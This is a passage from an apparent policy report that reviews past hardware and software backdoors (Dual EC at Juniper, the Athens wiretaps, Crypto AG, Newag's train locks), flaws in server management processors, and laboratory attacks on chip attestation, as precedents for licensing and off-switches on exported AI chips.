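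In September 2013, the *New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in its software. The case that the NSA kept d is circumstantial, since nobody outside the agency has produced it, but it is strong, because the NSA blocked an easy step that an honest designer could have taken to remove the suspicion.

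In 2008, Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, put Dual EC into the software of its NetScreen firewalls, which also encrypt traffic between offices over virtual private networks (VPNs). Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) cites a former intelligence official and three Juniper employees who said the Pentagon made some future contracts conditional on the use of Dual EC. Juniper told congressional investigators only that it had acted "at the request of a customer", according to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*.

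Juniper believed it had two safeguards. It used its own Q instead of the NSA's, and it passed Dual EC's output through a second generator before use. For *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reverse-engineered dozens of firmware versions and found that neither safeguard could be relied on. Juniper has never explained how it generated its Q, so somebody may have known the matching d. The second generator never ran in the default configuration, because a routine that prepared it set a shared counter to 32, the value at which the main loop was supposed to finish. The loop therefore exited immediately, and raw Dual EC output went straight to the VPN software. An accredited laboratory certified the product without noticing the problem.

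In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's Q with a different one. The change altered a few constants in the source code, and Juniper shipped it to customers in official releases. Bloomberg attributes the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. By that account, the group first stole source code from an engineer's computer, then got into the server where Juniper prepared new versions. China's foreign ministry objected to attribution without conclusive evidence.

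No outside test could have exposed the swap, because the numbers look equally random with either constant. Juniper found it in an internal code review and announced it in December 2015, more than three years after the swap. To check that the attack was practical, Checkoway and colleagues bought one of the firewalls, installed a Q for which they knew d, and decrypted connections in three configurations, using only the recorded traffic from each connection. It is still unknown whether the intruder read anyone's traffic. No victims other than Juniper had come forward by the time Bloomberg reported on the case.

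Checkoway and colleagues conclude that existing access makes an intruder's work much easier, since changing a constant is far less conspicuous than building a new way in. The same firewalls provide a partial counterexample. Somebody also inserted a master password, which relied on no earlier access mechanism, so an intruder who can edit a product's source code doesn't necessarily need one. (Bloomberg dates the password to 2014, but the researchers found it in firmware from April 2013, which is better evidence.) However, logging in with the password left a record that the intruder would have had to delete, whereas decrypting recorded traffic left no trace on the firewall.

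### Wiretaps that served someone else

The most complete takeover of an official access function happened in Greece. Ericsson, the Swedish manufacturer, supplied Vodafone Greece with telephone switches that could copy a call to a police line. Prevelakis and Spinellis (2007), in *The Athens Affair*, explain that software in the switch did the copying, while an optional management program let staff enter warrants and kept an auditable record. Vodafone hadn't bought the management program, but an upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying software anyway, so its network could tap calls without the tool for supervising taps.

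In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own code in three switches. They patched 29 blocks of software while the switches were running and used the copying function directly to send duplicates of calls to "shadow" mobile phones. The targets were about 100 people, including the prime minister, several other ministers, senior military officers, activists and an employee of the US embassy. The code, equivalent to about 6,500 lines, hid itself from the list of active programs. Typing six spaces after an ordinary command turned off the switch's transaction log.

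The intrusion came to light by accident after the intruders updated their code in January 2005 and the update stopped some text messages from getting through. Ericsson investigated the error reports and told Vodafone about the rogue software on 4 March. Four days later Vodafone's chief executive ordered technicians to remove it, which almost certainly warned the culprits before the police could trace the shadow phones. The next day the company's head of network planning, Costas Tsalikidis, was found hanged; investigators have established no link to the intrusion. The government told the public in February 2006, and the Greek communications-privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million that December. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who was responsible. The podcast Darknet Diaries lists among its sources a later report that a Greek prosecutor issued a warrant for an alleged CIA agent,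 but a warrant does not prove that the agent was responsible.

A 1994 law known as CALEA also requires American carriers to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group, had broken into several of these carriers. That November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the intruders had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The copied information was valuable because a foreign intelligence service could use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

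*Inside Salt Typhoon* (2025), an analysis by the security company DomainTools, describes a group that breaks in through flaws in equipment at the edge of a network and then takes what it finds, including lawful-intercept data. On that evidence, the intruders reached the wiretap systems after they had got in, so the public findings don't support the common view of Salt Typhoon as a second Athens, in which spies entered through those systems. The case still counts against such systems, because they gathered sensitive information in one place, but it doesn't show that carriers without them would have kept the intruders out.

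Officials have since disclosed more about the campaign's extent than about the wiretap systems. US investigators found that it hit more than 80 countries, according to Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon's Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*. In February 2026 an FBI cyber official, Michael Machtinger, said the threat was "still very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). The latest official inquiry, the House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (August 2026), concerns a different exposure. It found that the American units of three Chinese state carriers remain embedded in US internet infrastructure even though regulators have denied or revoked their licences. The committee also reported unusual internet routing that coincided with known Chinese hacks, which suggests but does not prove that the carriers played a role in them. The Global Times,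 a Communist Party newspaper, called the report politicised and technically unsupported, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing contests House Salt Typhoon report as Congress weighs a wider cleanup*.

The legal response shows that a law can require access without imposing an equally firm duty to secure it. CALEA was three decades old when the Federal Communications Commission ruled, in January 2025, that it obliges carriers to secure their networks. The privacy group EPIC (2025) lobbied to keep the ruling, but the commission withdrew it that November.

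### Access that worked: Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. Citing an internal CIA history, the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed in February 2020 that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. NSA experts helped weaken the designs, and the two owners read the traffic of customers such as Iran and Argentina. The German service left in the early 1990s, while the CIA stayed until 2018.

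This was a backdoor in the full sense, because the customers didn't know about it. Its makers used it for almost half a century. According to the reporting, a few friendly governments knew about the operation or received intelligence from it, but no public evidence shows that an adversary discovered the weaknesses and used them against other customers. The case is therefore evidence against the claim that outsiders always take over deliberate access.

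The Crypto AG scheme survived considerable suspicion. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, and American newspaper articles described much of the scheme in 1995. Crypto AG denied everything, and most of its employees could do so sincerely because they didn't know about the scheme. That is uncomfortable for a government weighing Nvidia's denial of a backdoor in the H20. The case shows that a well-regarded supplier in a neutral country could deceive expert buyers for decades, although it is not evidence about the H20 itself.

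### Locks in Polish trains

In 2022 several Impuls trains belonging to a regional railway in south-western Poland would not move after SPS, an independent workshop, had overhauled them. Newag, the manufacturer, had competed for the maintenance work and lost. SPS hired Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz of the Polish hacking group Dragon Sector, who extracted the software from the trains' control computers and compared versions.

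The group found code that disabled working trains under certain conditions. One version used satellite positioning to lock a train after it had stood for at least ten days within coordinates that matched the workshops of Newag's competitors. Other versions locked the train after a component was replaced or on a certain date. Pressing an undocumented sequence of buttons in the driver's cab cleared the lock. The group examined roughly 30 trains from several operators, found such code in most of them, and presented its work publicly in December 2023.

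Newag denied planting the locks, suggested that someone else had altered the software, and sued the researchers and the workshop. The evidence that the locks existed is strong, because the researchers could point to the code and the trains ran again once they had cleared it. That evidence doesn't establish who planted the locks, though locks that trigger in rival workshops would most obviously benefit Newag. If the allegation is right, the company that built the access used it against its own customers, and no outsider had to steal anything. Splitting a signing key among several holders would help in such a case only if some of them were independent of the manufacturer.

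### What a handful of cases can prove

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), written by fifteen computer scientists and security specialists including Blaze, made the general argument against "exceptional access", the proposal that companies design products so that police with a court order can read encrypted messages. It pointed out that secure systems now discard keys after use so that a later break-in exposes no old messages, whereas exceptional access would require someone to keep a way of recovering those keys. It also argued that adding an access mechanism makes a system more complex and therefore more prone to flaws. Finally, it warned that attackers would have reason to put enormous effort into stealing the access keys, because a single theft would give them access to everything. Checkoway and colleagues added a danger from Juniper's experience, which is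 that an intruder may not need to steal the key if he can change the access mechanism to work with a key of his own.

A defender of access can reply that these cases were selected and so give no failure rate. People write about Athens because it went wrong, but not about the many telephone switches whose wiretap functions must have served only the police for twenty years. To calculate a rate, one would need to count all the products with deliberate access and how long each was in use. For example, if 100 carriers each ran such a function for 20 years and there were two serious takeovers, the rate would be one per 1,000 carrier-years. If another eight takeovers went unnoticed, it would be one per 200. Nobody has reliable figures for the number of takeovers or the total years of use.

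The reply is correct. Successful access stays secret, as Crypto AG's did, so the public list leaves out successes. But the list probably leaves out failures too, since Juniper's intruder went undetected for more than three years and a botched update exposed the one in Greece. Susan Landau, another of the fifteen, has reported that when the NSA tested switches with CALEA wiretap functions before military use, it found security problems in every one that manufacturers submitted. These results come closer to a failure rate than a list of scandals does because they cover every switch submitted, but they count flaws, and many flaws never lead to a break-in.

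These cases are enough to refute a promise that only authorised people will ever use a mechanism, but they can't support the claim, often made by critics of chip controls, that misuse is inevitable. For policy, the size of a failure matters as well as its frequency. A thousand carriers with separate systems will mostly fail separately, whereas a single licensing key for every exported AI chip could put all the chips at risk at once, so even a very low failure rate might be too high.

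### From wiretaps to off-switches

Newag's locks are the closest precedent for an off-switch. They stopped expensive machines, and one version did so based on location, a kind of geofencing that the American bill does not require. Unlike a legal mandate, which would be public, the locks were secret. If the railway had known about them, it could have demanded the unlock sequence in the contract.

Clipper encrypted conversations, but it resembles a usage licence. Its chip refused to decrypt without a valid field, much as a licensed chip would refuse to run without a valid licence, and in both cases the likely attacker is the owner. Blaze's attack wouldn't work against a well-designed licence, because the chip can check a full digital signature with the issuer's public key, and guessing a signature would take longer than the age of the universe. The dilemma about wrong attempts still applies,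 because if a chip locks itself after repeated bad licences, anyone who can send it bad licences can switch it off.

The Juniper and Greek cases involved eavesdropping, and the part that applies to AI chips is how the intruders took control. Someone inside a chip maker's build system could replace the licence issuer's public key before the company signed the firmware, and every chip would accept the result as genuine. One difference that helps defenders is that real licences would then stop working at the next renewal, and owners would notice. A careful intruder would therefore add a second key and leave the first in place. The Greek case shows the risk of dormant functions. A chip that ships with an off-switch nobody has activated still contains code that an intruder can call, perhaps without the logging that an active system would have.

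Salt Typhoon is more relevant to location checks. Spies would want the register of exported chips proposed in the American bill for much the same reason they would want a list of wiretap targets.

Misuse of an off-switch would also be easier to notice than eavesdropping. An eavesdropper gains from years of secret use, and the victim may never find out. A chip's owners would notice within minutes if it stopped, so an off-switch offers little to a spy who wants to stay hidden. But an attacker who wanted to halt a rival's data centres in a crisis would need to use it only once, and could hold the access unused for years beforehand. A long record without incidents would therefore be poor evidence that nobody had that access.

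## Security flaws found in the management processors of shipped hardware

Makers include most privileged parts in today's computers so that owners can start, repair and update their machines, often remotely, and not to give police or spies access. Researchers have looked for accidental flaws in many of these parts, including some beside AI chips. How serious a flaw is depends on what access an attacker needs to exploit it, what control the flaw gives them, how many devices share it, and whether an update can fix it.

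### Intel's remote administration feature

Many business computers with Intel processors contain a management processor called the Management Engine. One of its functions, Active Management Technology (AMT), lets a company's technicians control a machine over the network through a built-in web page. *Silent Bob is Silent* describes how researchers at the security company Embedi found a way past the AMT login in February 2017 while studying the Management Engine's firmware. Intel published a critical advisory on 1 May, according to eWeek's *Intel Warns of Active Management Technology Vulnerability* (2017).

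If the owner had set up Intel's AMT, anyone who could reach its web page over the network could become its administrator without a password. If the owner had not, someone with an ordinary account on the machine could set it up and gain the same control, according to AttackerKB's *CVE-2017-5689*. The flaw affected essentially every Intel platform sold with AMT or two related products between 2008 and 2017, according to CERT-EU's *UPDATE Critical Privileges Escalation Vulnerability in Intel AMT Service*. A firmware update fixed the flaw, and Intel published a workaround for owners who couldn't install the update. Owners who had never turned AMT on were safe from strangers on the network, but they would not have had that protection if AMT had been compulsory.

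### Management processors on server boards

The management processor on a server board has similar powers. Several server makers build MegaRAC, management software from the American company AMI, into their products. In March 2025 the firmware-security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw that let an attacker bypass MegaRAC's login remotely without an account (Eclypsium, *A Historic First*). AMI gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*. The Hacker News (2025) lists HPE's Cray XD670, a server built around eight Nvidia GPUs, among the products confirmed to have the flaw.

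The entry for *CVE-2024-54085* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database links to press reports that the flaw endangered thousands of servers and let hackers "brick" (permanently disable) them. This gave attackers something close to an off-switch, but only for servers whose management processors they could reach.

AMI released a patch on 11 March 2025. Each server maker then had to build the patch into its own firmware, and owners had to take machines out of service to install it. On 25 June, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting. According to Eclypsium, it was the first flaw in a board management processor on the list. CISA's notice did not identify the attackers or their victims.

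An older weakness, in the 2004 IPMI 2.0 standard for managing servers remotely, has no patch. Before anyone has logged in, a server using the standard gives out a value derived from the account's password. An attacker can then test guesses against that value on their own computers without causing any failed logins. Dell calls this an inherent problem with the specification, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026).

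In May 2026 the Israeli security company Lava found 36,872 management processors reachable from the public internet, and 24,650 of them gave out password hashes before login. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that Lava could have recovered about a third of the passwords from public word lists or predictable factory formats. Two belonged to servers at an American company that rents out GPUs, which fixed the problem after Lava reported it.

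HD Moore, co-founder of the network-security company runZero, presented a wider study at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026. Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that he had confirmed 123 flaws across eight vendors, most of them still unpatched. With several of them, an attacker who had no password could end up running code on the server's main processor. Some of the exposed machines held a million dollars' worth of GPUs behind a web login with no password. Supermicro's fix for the IPMI leak created a new flaw, because it added a fixed password that attackers could use to get past the login.

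Flaws have also been found in OpenBMC, a shared open-source project whose code runs in Supermicro's newest servers, machines at Google, and Nvidia's BlueField networking products. *Lights Out* (todb, September 2026) published runZero's disclosure of critical flaws in the project. Moore found that an attacker could log in as any user because, under some conditions, the software fell back on a default key written in its own code. A flaw in shared code spreads to every product built on it, but a single fix can also serve them all.

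Nvidia's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in management firmware used in data centres and built nine working exploits, according to the company's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. Nvidia's GPU boards also have their own management controller. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw, published in March 2025, in the controller on eight-GPU Hopper boards. Someone with administrator access to the server's management processor could also become administrator of the GPU board's controller, and could then run code on it, tamper with data or stop it from working.

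A second GCVE (2025) entry, from September, describes the same kind of flaw in Nvidia's newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. Nvidia patched the Hopper flaw together with a less serious one in the GPU's own startup firmware, according to heise's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable*. In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) recorded a firmware flaw in the DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop AI computer. This flaw, too, requires an attacker who already has privileged access.

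The two flaws in the GPU boards' controllers are useful only to someone who already controls the server's management processor, but Lava's and Moore's results suggest that gaining that control is often easy. The damage is also limited in that none of these records describes a GPU running firmware that Nvidia had not signed.

### AMD's microcode signatures

AMD can correct a processor's microcode, its lowest layer of instructions, after sale by issuing signed patches. The signature check should block forged patches even when an intruder controls the rest of the machine, but five researchers at Google found that they could forge the signature. They named the flaw EntrySign and reported it to AMD on 25 September 2024, and AMD had a fix by 17 December, according to CyberInsider. The two companies disclosed it in February 2025, after a computer maker's update page accidentally revealed that a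 flaw existed.

Makers usually sign a file's hash rather than the file itself, which is safe only if nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. AMD calculated its hashes with AES-CMAC, which offers this protection only against people who don't know its key. The key was unlikely to stay secret because the processor needs it to check a patch. According to TechSpot, AMD had used an example key from NIST's public documentation since the first Zen processors, so nobody had to extract it. The researchers could therefore produce patches that the processor accepted as AMD's own, without stealing AMD's private signing key.

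The demonstration changed the processor's random-number instruction so that it always returned 4. According to Google's notice on the Openwall security mailing list (2025), the patch also marked each result as invalid, so correctly written software would not rely on it. A real attacker would leave out that precaution and, as with Dual EC, could then predict secret keys.

Exploiting the flaw requires administrator rights on the machine. Most outsiders lack these rights, but a cloud operator has them, and confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the operator. The flaw affects the first five generations of AMD's Zen processors, which include server and laptop chips.

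The faulty check is in the processor's read-only memory, but AMD could still fix it with corrected microcode that loads at startup and blocks forged patches. Because the correction must load early, Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that an operating-system update alone isn't enough and that owners need new startup firmware from the computer's maker. AMD says customers can confirm the fix through the processor's attestation report.

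### Undocumented hardware in the iPhone

In December 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky described an undocumented function in Apple's chips that attackers had used in a spying campaign it called Operation Triangulation. The campaign had been active since 2019. The attack began with an iMessage carrying a malicious attachment, and it worked even if the victim didn't open the attachment. The attackers then used four previously unknown flaws to take complete control of the phone, according to Kaspersky (2023).

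The Triangulation attackers had to bypass a hardware protection that stops even privileged software from changing certain memory. They did this by writing to hardware registers that Apple's firmware did not use, supplying a hash of the data with each write. The hash requirement makes a chance discovery unlikely, and Kaspersky's researchers write on Securelist that they could not fully understand this part of the attack. Vumetric's *iPhone Triangulation attack abused undocumented hardware feature* (2023) reports that they suspect Apple left the function in by mistake or for debugging and testing.

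The function was in Apple's A12 to A16 chips, according to iTnews' *"Forgotten" debugging registers enabled Triangulation exploit against iPhones*. The number of victims is uncertain. The Record reports that the Russian government accused the United States of hacking thousands of iPhones, that Apple denied the allegations, and that Kaspersky blamed no government. Apple issued a fix in July 2023. An update cannot remove circuitry, so the fix has to block access to it.

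The Apple case is relevant to the dispute over Nvidia's chips because it shows that an undocumented function can remain in several generations of a widely used processor. If Kaspersky's guess is right, Apple's managers could have denied in good faith that the function existed.

### The boot flaw in Nvidia's Tegra

Some flaws cannot be blocked by later software. In April 2018 Katherine Temkin, of the console-hacking group ReSwitched, disclosed one in Tegra, Nvidia's family of chips for tablets and game consoles. It was in the unchangeable boot ROM, in a recovery mode that takes commands over USB. Temkin explains in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that the flaw takes effect before any of the chip's locks do. It therefore compromised the whole root of trust, and anyone who used it could run their own code and read secrets from the chip's fuses.

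NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail* describes a flaw in chips released before 2016. To exploit it, an attacker needed physical access to the device and had to force it into recovery mode. Packet Storm's *The Unpatchable Exploit That Makes Every Current Nintendo Switch Hackable* reported that the affected chips were in every Nintendo Switch then available. They were also in Google's Pixel C tablet and Nvidia's Shield. Nvidia could correct the code in future chips but not in those already sold.

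Many Switch owners welcomed the flaw because it let them run software that Nintendo had not approved. An AI chip owner who wanted to escape a licence check would be in much the same position, with physical access to the hardware and plenty of time. If the check depended on a flawed boot ROM, the owner might be able to bypass it for the rest of the chip's life.

### Nvidia's stolen certificates

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had taken employee passwords and proprietary information, but did not confirm the group's claim to have a terabyte of files, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022). The group then published two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign software for Windows.

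Within days of the leak, criminals were using two stolen Nvidia code-signing certificates to sign malware, including password-stealing tools and remote-access programs (Dissent, 2022, *Malware now using stolen NVIDIA code signing certificates*). Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with some certificates issued before 29 July 2015, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. An attacker still had to get the malicious file onto a computer, where the signature made it look trustworthy. No estimate exists of how many computers were affected.

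The certificates that Lapsus$ stole from Nvidia were for signing Windows software, not the firmware that a GPU checks at startup, and there is no public evidence that the group obtained the firmware keys. The theft still shows that intruders can reach signing material at Nvidia, which would probably sign any licence check for its chips. It also shows why expiry dates give limited protection, since they work only if the devices that check signatures enforce them. An update can make a PC reject a stolen certificate, but a chip with the hash of a compromised key in its fuses can reject that key only if its designers built in a way to revoke it.

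### The mining limiter

Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining is the nearest precedent for restricting what a sold chip may compute. In early 2021, Ethereum miners were buying up graphics cards meant for video games. Nvidia designed its new RTX 3060 card to detect Ethereum mining and limit it to about 25 million mining calculations per second, roughly half the normal rate, without slowing games. Nvidia spokesman Brian Del Rizzo wrote on 18 February that the limiter was "not just a driver thing" and described a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

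The limiter failed less than four weeks later, on about 15 March, according to the dates in Tyson's *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* (2021). Nvidia had released a test driver containing internal development code that removed the limit in some configurations, and nobody had broken the handshake. With this driver, the card ran at 45 to 50 million calculations per second, according to Notebookcheck. The signature checks did not block the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies.

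From May 2021, Nvidia put a revised mining limiter on most of its later cards. That August the mining company NiceHash released software that restored 70% of full mining speed, and on 7 May 2022 it announced a complete bypass for all but two models (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*; The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate*, 2022). Those two had a third version of the limiter, and NiceHash soon reached 90% of full speed on them (Tom's Hardware, *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*). Users needed only NiceHash's mining program and did not have to change the hardware.

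The revised limiter therefore worked fully for about three months and partly for another nine. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so even an imperfect limiter reduced miners' earnings for much of the time that it mattered. An export-control official might consider a year's delay worthwhile, particularly for chips that lose value quickly, but it would not be enough if the control had to last for a chip's whole working life.

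The first failure applies directly to usage licences, because a maker can defeat its own restriction by signing a single file by mistake. If the file were a licence, an expiry date would limit the damage, but it would not help if the file were firmware that skipped the licence check. The later failures are less relevant to licences. The limiter had to distinguish mining from other work, which gave NiceHash something to disguise or work around, whereas a licence that stops all work does not need to make that distinction. The limiter's failures also harmed Nvidia's sales policy without making the cards' owners less secure, so they are evidence about evading restrictions, not about intruders.

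### The cases compared

| Case | Access needed | Control gained | Devices affected | Can an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel AMT, 2017 | Network access if AMT was set up, otherwise a local account | Remote administration | Nearly all Intel platforms with AMT or related products, 2008 to 2017 | Yes |
| AMI MegaRAC, 2025 | Network access, no password | Management processor, including power and firmware | Thousands of servers, by press accounts | Yes, through each server maker |
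| IPMI password leak, known since 2013 | Network access | A value for testing password guesses | 24,650 found on the public internet in 2026 | No, but owners can turn IPMI off |
| OpenBMC login flaw, 2026 | Network access, no password | Login as any user | Products from several makers, no count | Yes in principle |
| Nvidia GPU-board controllers, 2025 | Administrator of the server's management processor | Administration of the GPU board's controller | Certain Hopper and Blackwell systems, no count | Yes |
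| AMD microcode, 2025 | Local administrator | Altered processor instructions | Zen processors, first to fifth generation | Yes, with new startup firmware |
| Apple's undocumented registers, 2023 | A malicious message, plus other flaws | Complete control of the phone | Devices with A12 to A16 chips | Yes, by blocking access |
| Nvidia Tegra, 2018 | Physical access | The whole root of trust | Every Switch then available, and some tablets and media players | No |
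| Stolen Nvidia certificates, 2022 | A way to put a file on the computer | Malware that Windows trusts | Windows computers, no count | Only by making Windows reject them |
| Mining limiter, 2021 and 2022 | Ownership of the card | Full or nearly full mining speed | Most RTX 30 cards | Nvidia revised it, and NiceHash got around the revisions |

### Flaws without a denominator

This list, like the cases of deliberate access, can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because privileged components that researchers examine and find secure are seldom reported. But Intel, AMD, Apple and Nvidia have all shipped serious flaws in such components, so officials can't assume that a capable company will make a new one secure.

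Moore's study, presented in the slides *DEFCON34 LightsOut*, comes closest to giving a rate for one kind of part. In a sample from companies' internal networks, an attacker could easily take over 12% of board management processors before his findings and 30% after them. For those exposed to the internet, the share rose from 8% to 21%. These figures include machines with default or weak passwords, so they reflect owners' carelessness as well as product flaws. They count machines that an attacker could take over, and the number that attackers have taken over is unknown. The share rose from 12% to 30% because Moore looked harder for flaws, without any change to the machines, so a low count of known flaws in a new chip may only mean that few people have looked.

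The two cases in which owners bypassed a restriction on their own hardware, Tegra and the mining limiter, both involved consumer products that hobbyists could afford to experiment on, but few independent researchers can risk ruining a data-centre GPU. The lack of a published break of the Hopper or Blackwell boot chain may reflect better engineering, less scrutiny, or both.

These parts also help fix security flaws. AMD repaired its microcode flaw through the same update mechanism that the flaw had compromised, and customers can check the repair by attestation. Board management processors let a few technicians install urgent firmware on thousands of servers. If makers removed these parts, attackers would lose a target, but many other flaws would go unpatched for longer. The benefit depends on owners installing the updates, and the AMI patch had been out for more than three months when CISA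 warned of active attacks.

Most advice to owners is about isolation. Kerner recommends putting management traffic on a separate network and turning off unneeded functions. Owners can do this because usually only their own technicians need to reach a management processor. An online licence or location check, however, would have to exchange messages with a party outside the data centre, and the owner could not turn it off if the law required it.

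## How attestation works and what laboratory attacks on it have shown

Attestation is a chip's signed statement of its identity and software. It can give an export authority or licence issuer a reason to believe messages from the chip, which they need because the chip's owner controls the network and most of the software in between. In 2025, however, researchers forged such statements for a server's main processor using less than $1,000 worth of equipment.

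### The exchange, step by step

The party that wants proof, called the verifier, sends the device a random number. Because the number is new, the device can't reply with a statement that it signed last month. While starting up, the device has already measured its software, which means that it computed a hash of each piece of code it loaded. It now combines these measurements with the random number and signs the result with a private key that derives from a secret fixed in the chip. If m is the list of measurements, r the random number and k the private key, the device returns m together with the signature

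Sign(k, (m, r)).

The verifier checks that the signature is valid for both m and the r it sent. It then follows a chain of certificates from the device's key up to the manufacturer's. Each certificate is a signed statement that a particular key is genuine. Finally, the verifier compares each measurement in m with a list of expected values.

Gu and colleagues traced this process on an H100. At startup, the GPU derives the attestation key, which signs the reports, from the identity key in its fuses and measurements of its firmware. A chain of five certificates covers the attestation key, the individual GPU, the provisioner, the GPU model and Nvidia's root key. The GPU supplies the first two certificates and the driver supplies the rest, but the verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root and a matching false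 chain. The verifier also checks with an online Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked.

The GPU's report holds 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and the startup firmware. The verifier uses these versions to fetch the right list of expected values from another Nvidia service, so Nvidia also decides which measurements count as correct. The verifier checks the signature on the list before comparing the measurements with the expected values. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

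### A server with an Nvidia accelerator

A GPU can't run a protected job alone, because the data reaches it through the server's main processor. Suppose a hospital rents a server with an Intel processor and a Blackwell GPU to run an AI model on patient records. The processor keeps this work in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the server's operator should not be able to read. The processor signs a report on the virtual machine, which Intel calls a quote, and the GPU signs a report on itself. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote customer checks the two reports together. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after the checks succeed.

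Software inside the virtual machine links the two reports. The quote shows the hospital that the virtual machine started with the right software, including the program that checks the GPU. That program challenges the GPU and examines its report, while the driver sets up encrypted communication with the GPU. Even if the hospital also receives the GPU's report, it relies on the software in the virtual machine to confirm that the report came from the GPU in this server and not from another genuine GPU. Anyone who can forge the quote can replace that software with a program that approves anything.

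### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that someone with this key signed this measurement after the verifier sent its random number, but not that the code is harmless. Juniper's firewalls would have passed attestation even after an intruder swapped Juniper's constant, because Juniper itself shipped the altered code and would have listed its hash as correct.

Each attestation report is newly signed, but its measurements are usually taken at startup, so an attack on the running software may not change them. The measurements also cover only what the designers chose to measure. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* cites a 2025 attack by Takekoshi and colleagues in which a malicious host injected code into a protected virtual machine through configuration tables not included in the startup measurement.

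Attestation also does not show where the chip is. A diverted GPU signs the same report in Shenzhen as in Singapore, as long as the verifier's messages reach it. An owner who has moved chips to a forbidden country can therefore pass a plain attestation check without breaking the chips' security, which is why proposals for verifying location add a timing test.

Finally, the verifier has to assume that the key has never left the chip. Anyone who has copied the key can use an ordinary computer to sign any measurements they choose. Laboratory attacks in 2025 showed that the key can be copied cheaply.

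### Three attacks on server memory

Confidential computing encrypts a protected program's data before the data leaves the processor for the server's memory modules. On current servers the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An eavesdropper on the wires between processor and memory can't read the data directly but can see when a value recurs, and can sometimes work out what it stands for. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), this encryption is weaker than that in Intel's earlier PC chips. Intel accepted the weaker encryption to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

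This kind of eavesdropping requires an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) had already used one against Intel processors in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. They thought the cost and expertise needed might deter the general public but not a strongly motivated attacker. Chuang and colleagues report that this earlier work cited a cost of about $170,000.

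Three studies in 2025 greatly reduced the cost of these attacks. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, a joint project with the University of Birmingham. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University then presented WireTap, which SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* summarises, and in October they presented TEE.fail. All three attacks targeted SGX, Intel's protection for single programs. Battering RAM and TEE.fail also targeted SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for whole virtual machines, and TEE.fail targeted TDX as well, Intel's equivalent of SEV-SNP.

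| Study | Systems tested | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | A custom module costing under €50 | Sensitive data, and the ability to corrupt or replay encrypted memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | An interposer built from second-hand electronics | A machine's attestation key, within 45 minutes |
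| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeon, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, with DDR5 memory | An interposer and second-hand analyser, under $1,000 | An Intel key that certifies attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected program on AMD |

Battering RAM's interposer can alter memory traffic as well as observe it, while those used in WireTap and TEE.fail only observe it. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally at first, so a check at startup would miss it. The Hacker News (2025) quotes its makers as saying that it later turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch". All three attacks require someone to install the interposer by hand. Chuang and colleagues also modified the server's operating system, so their attacker is in effect the operator.

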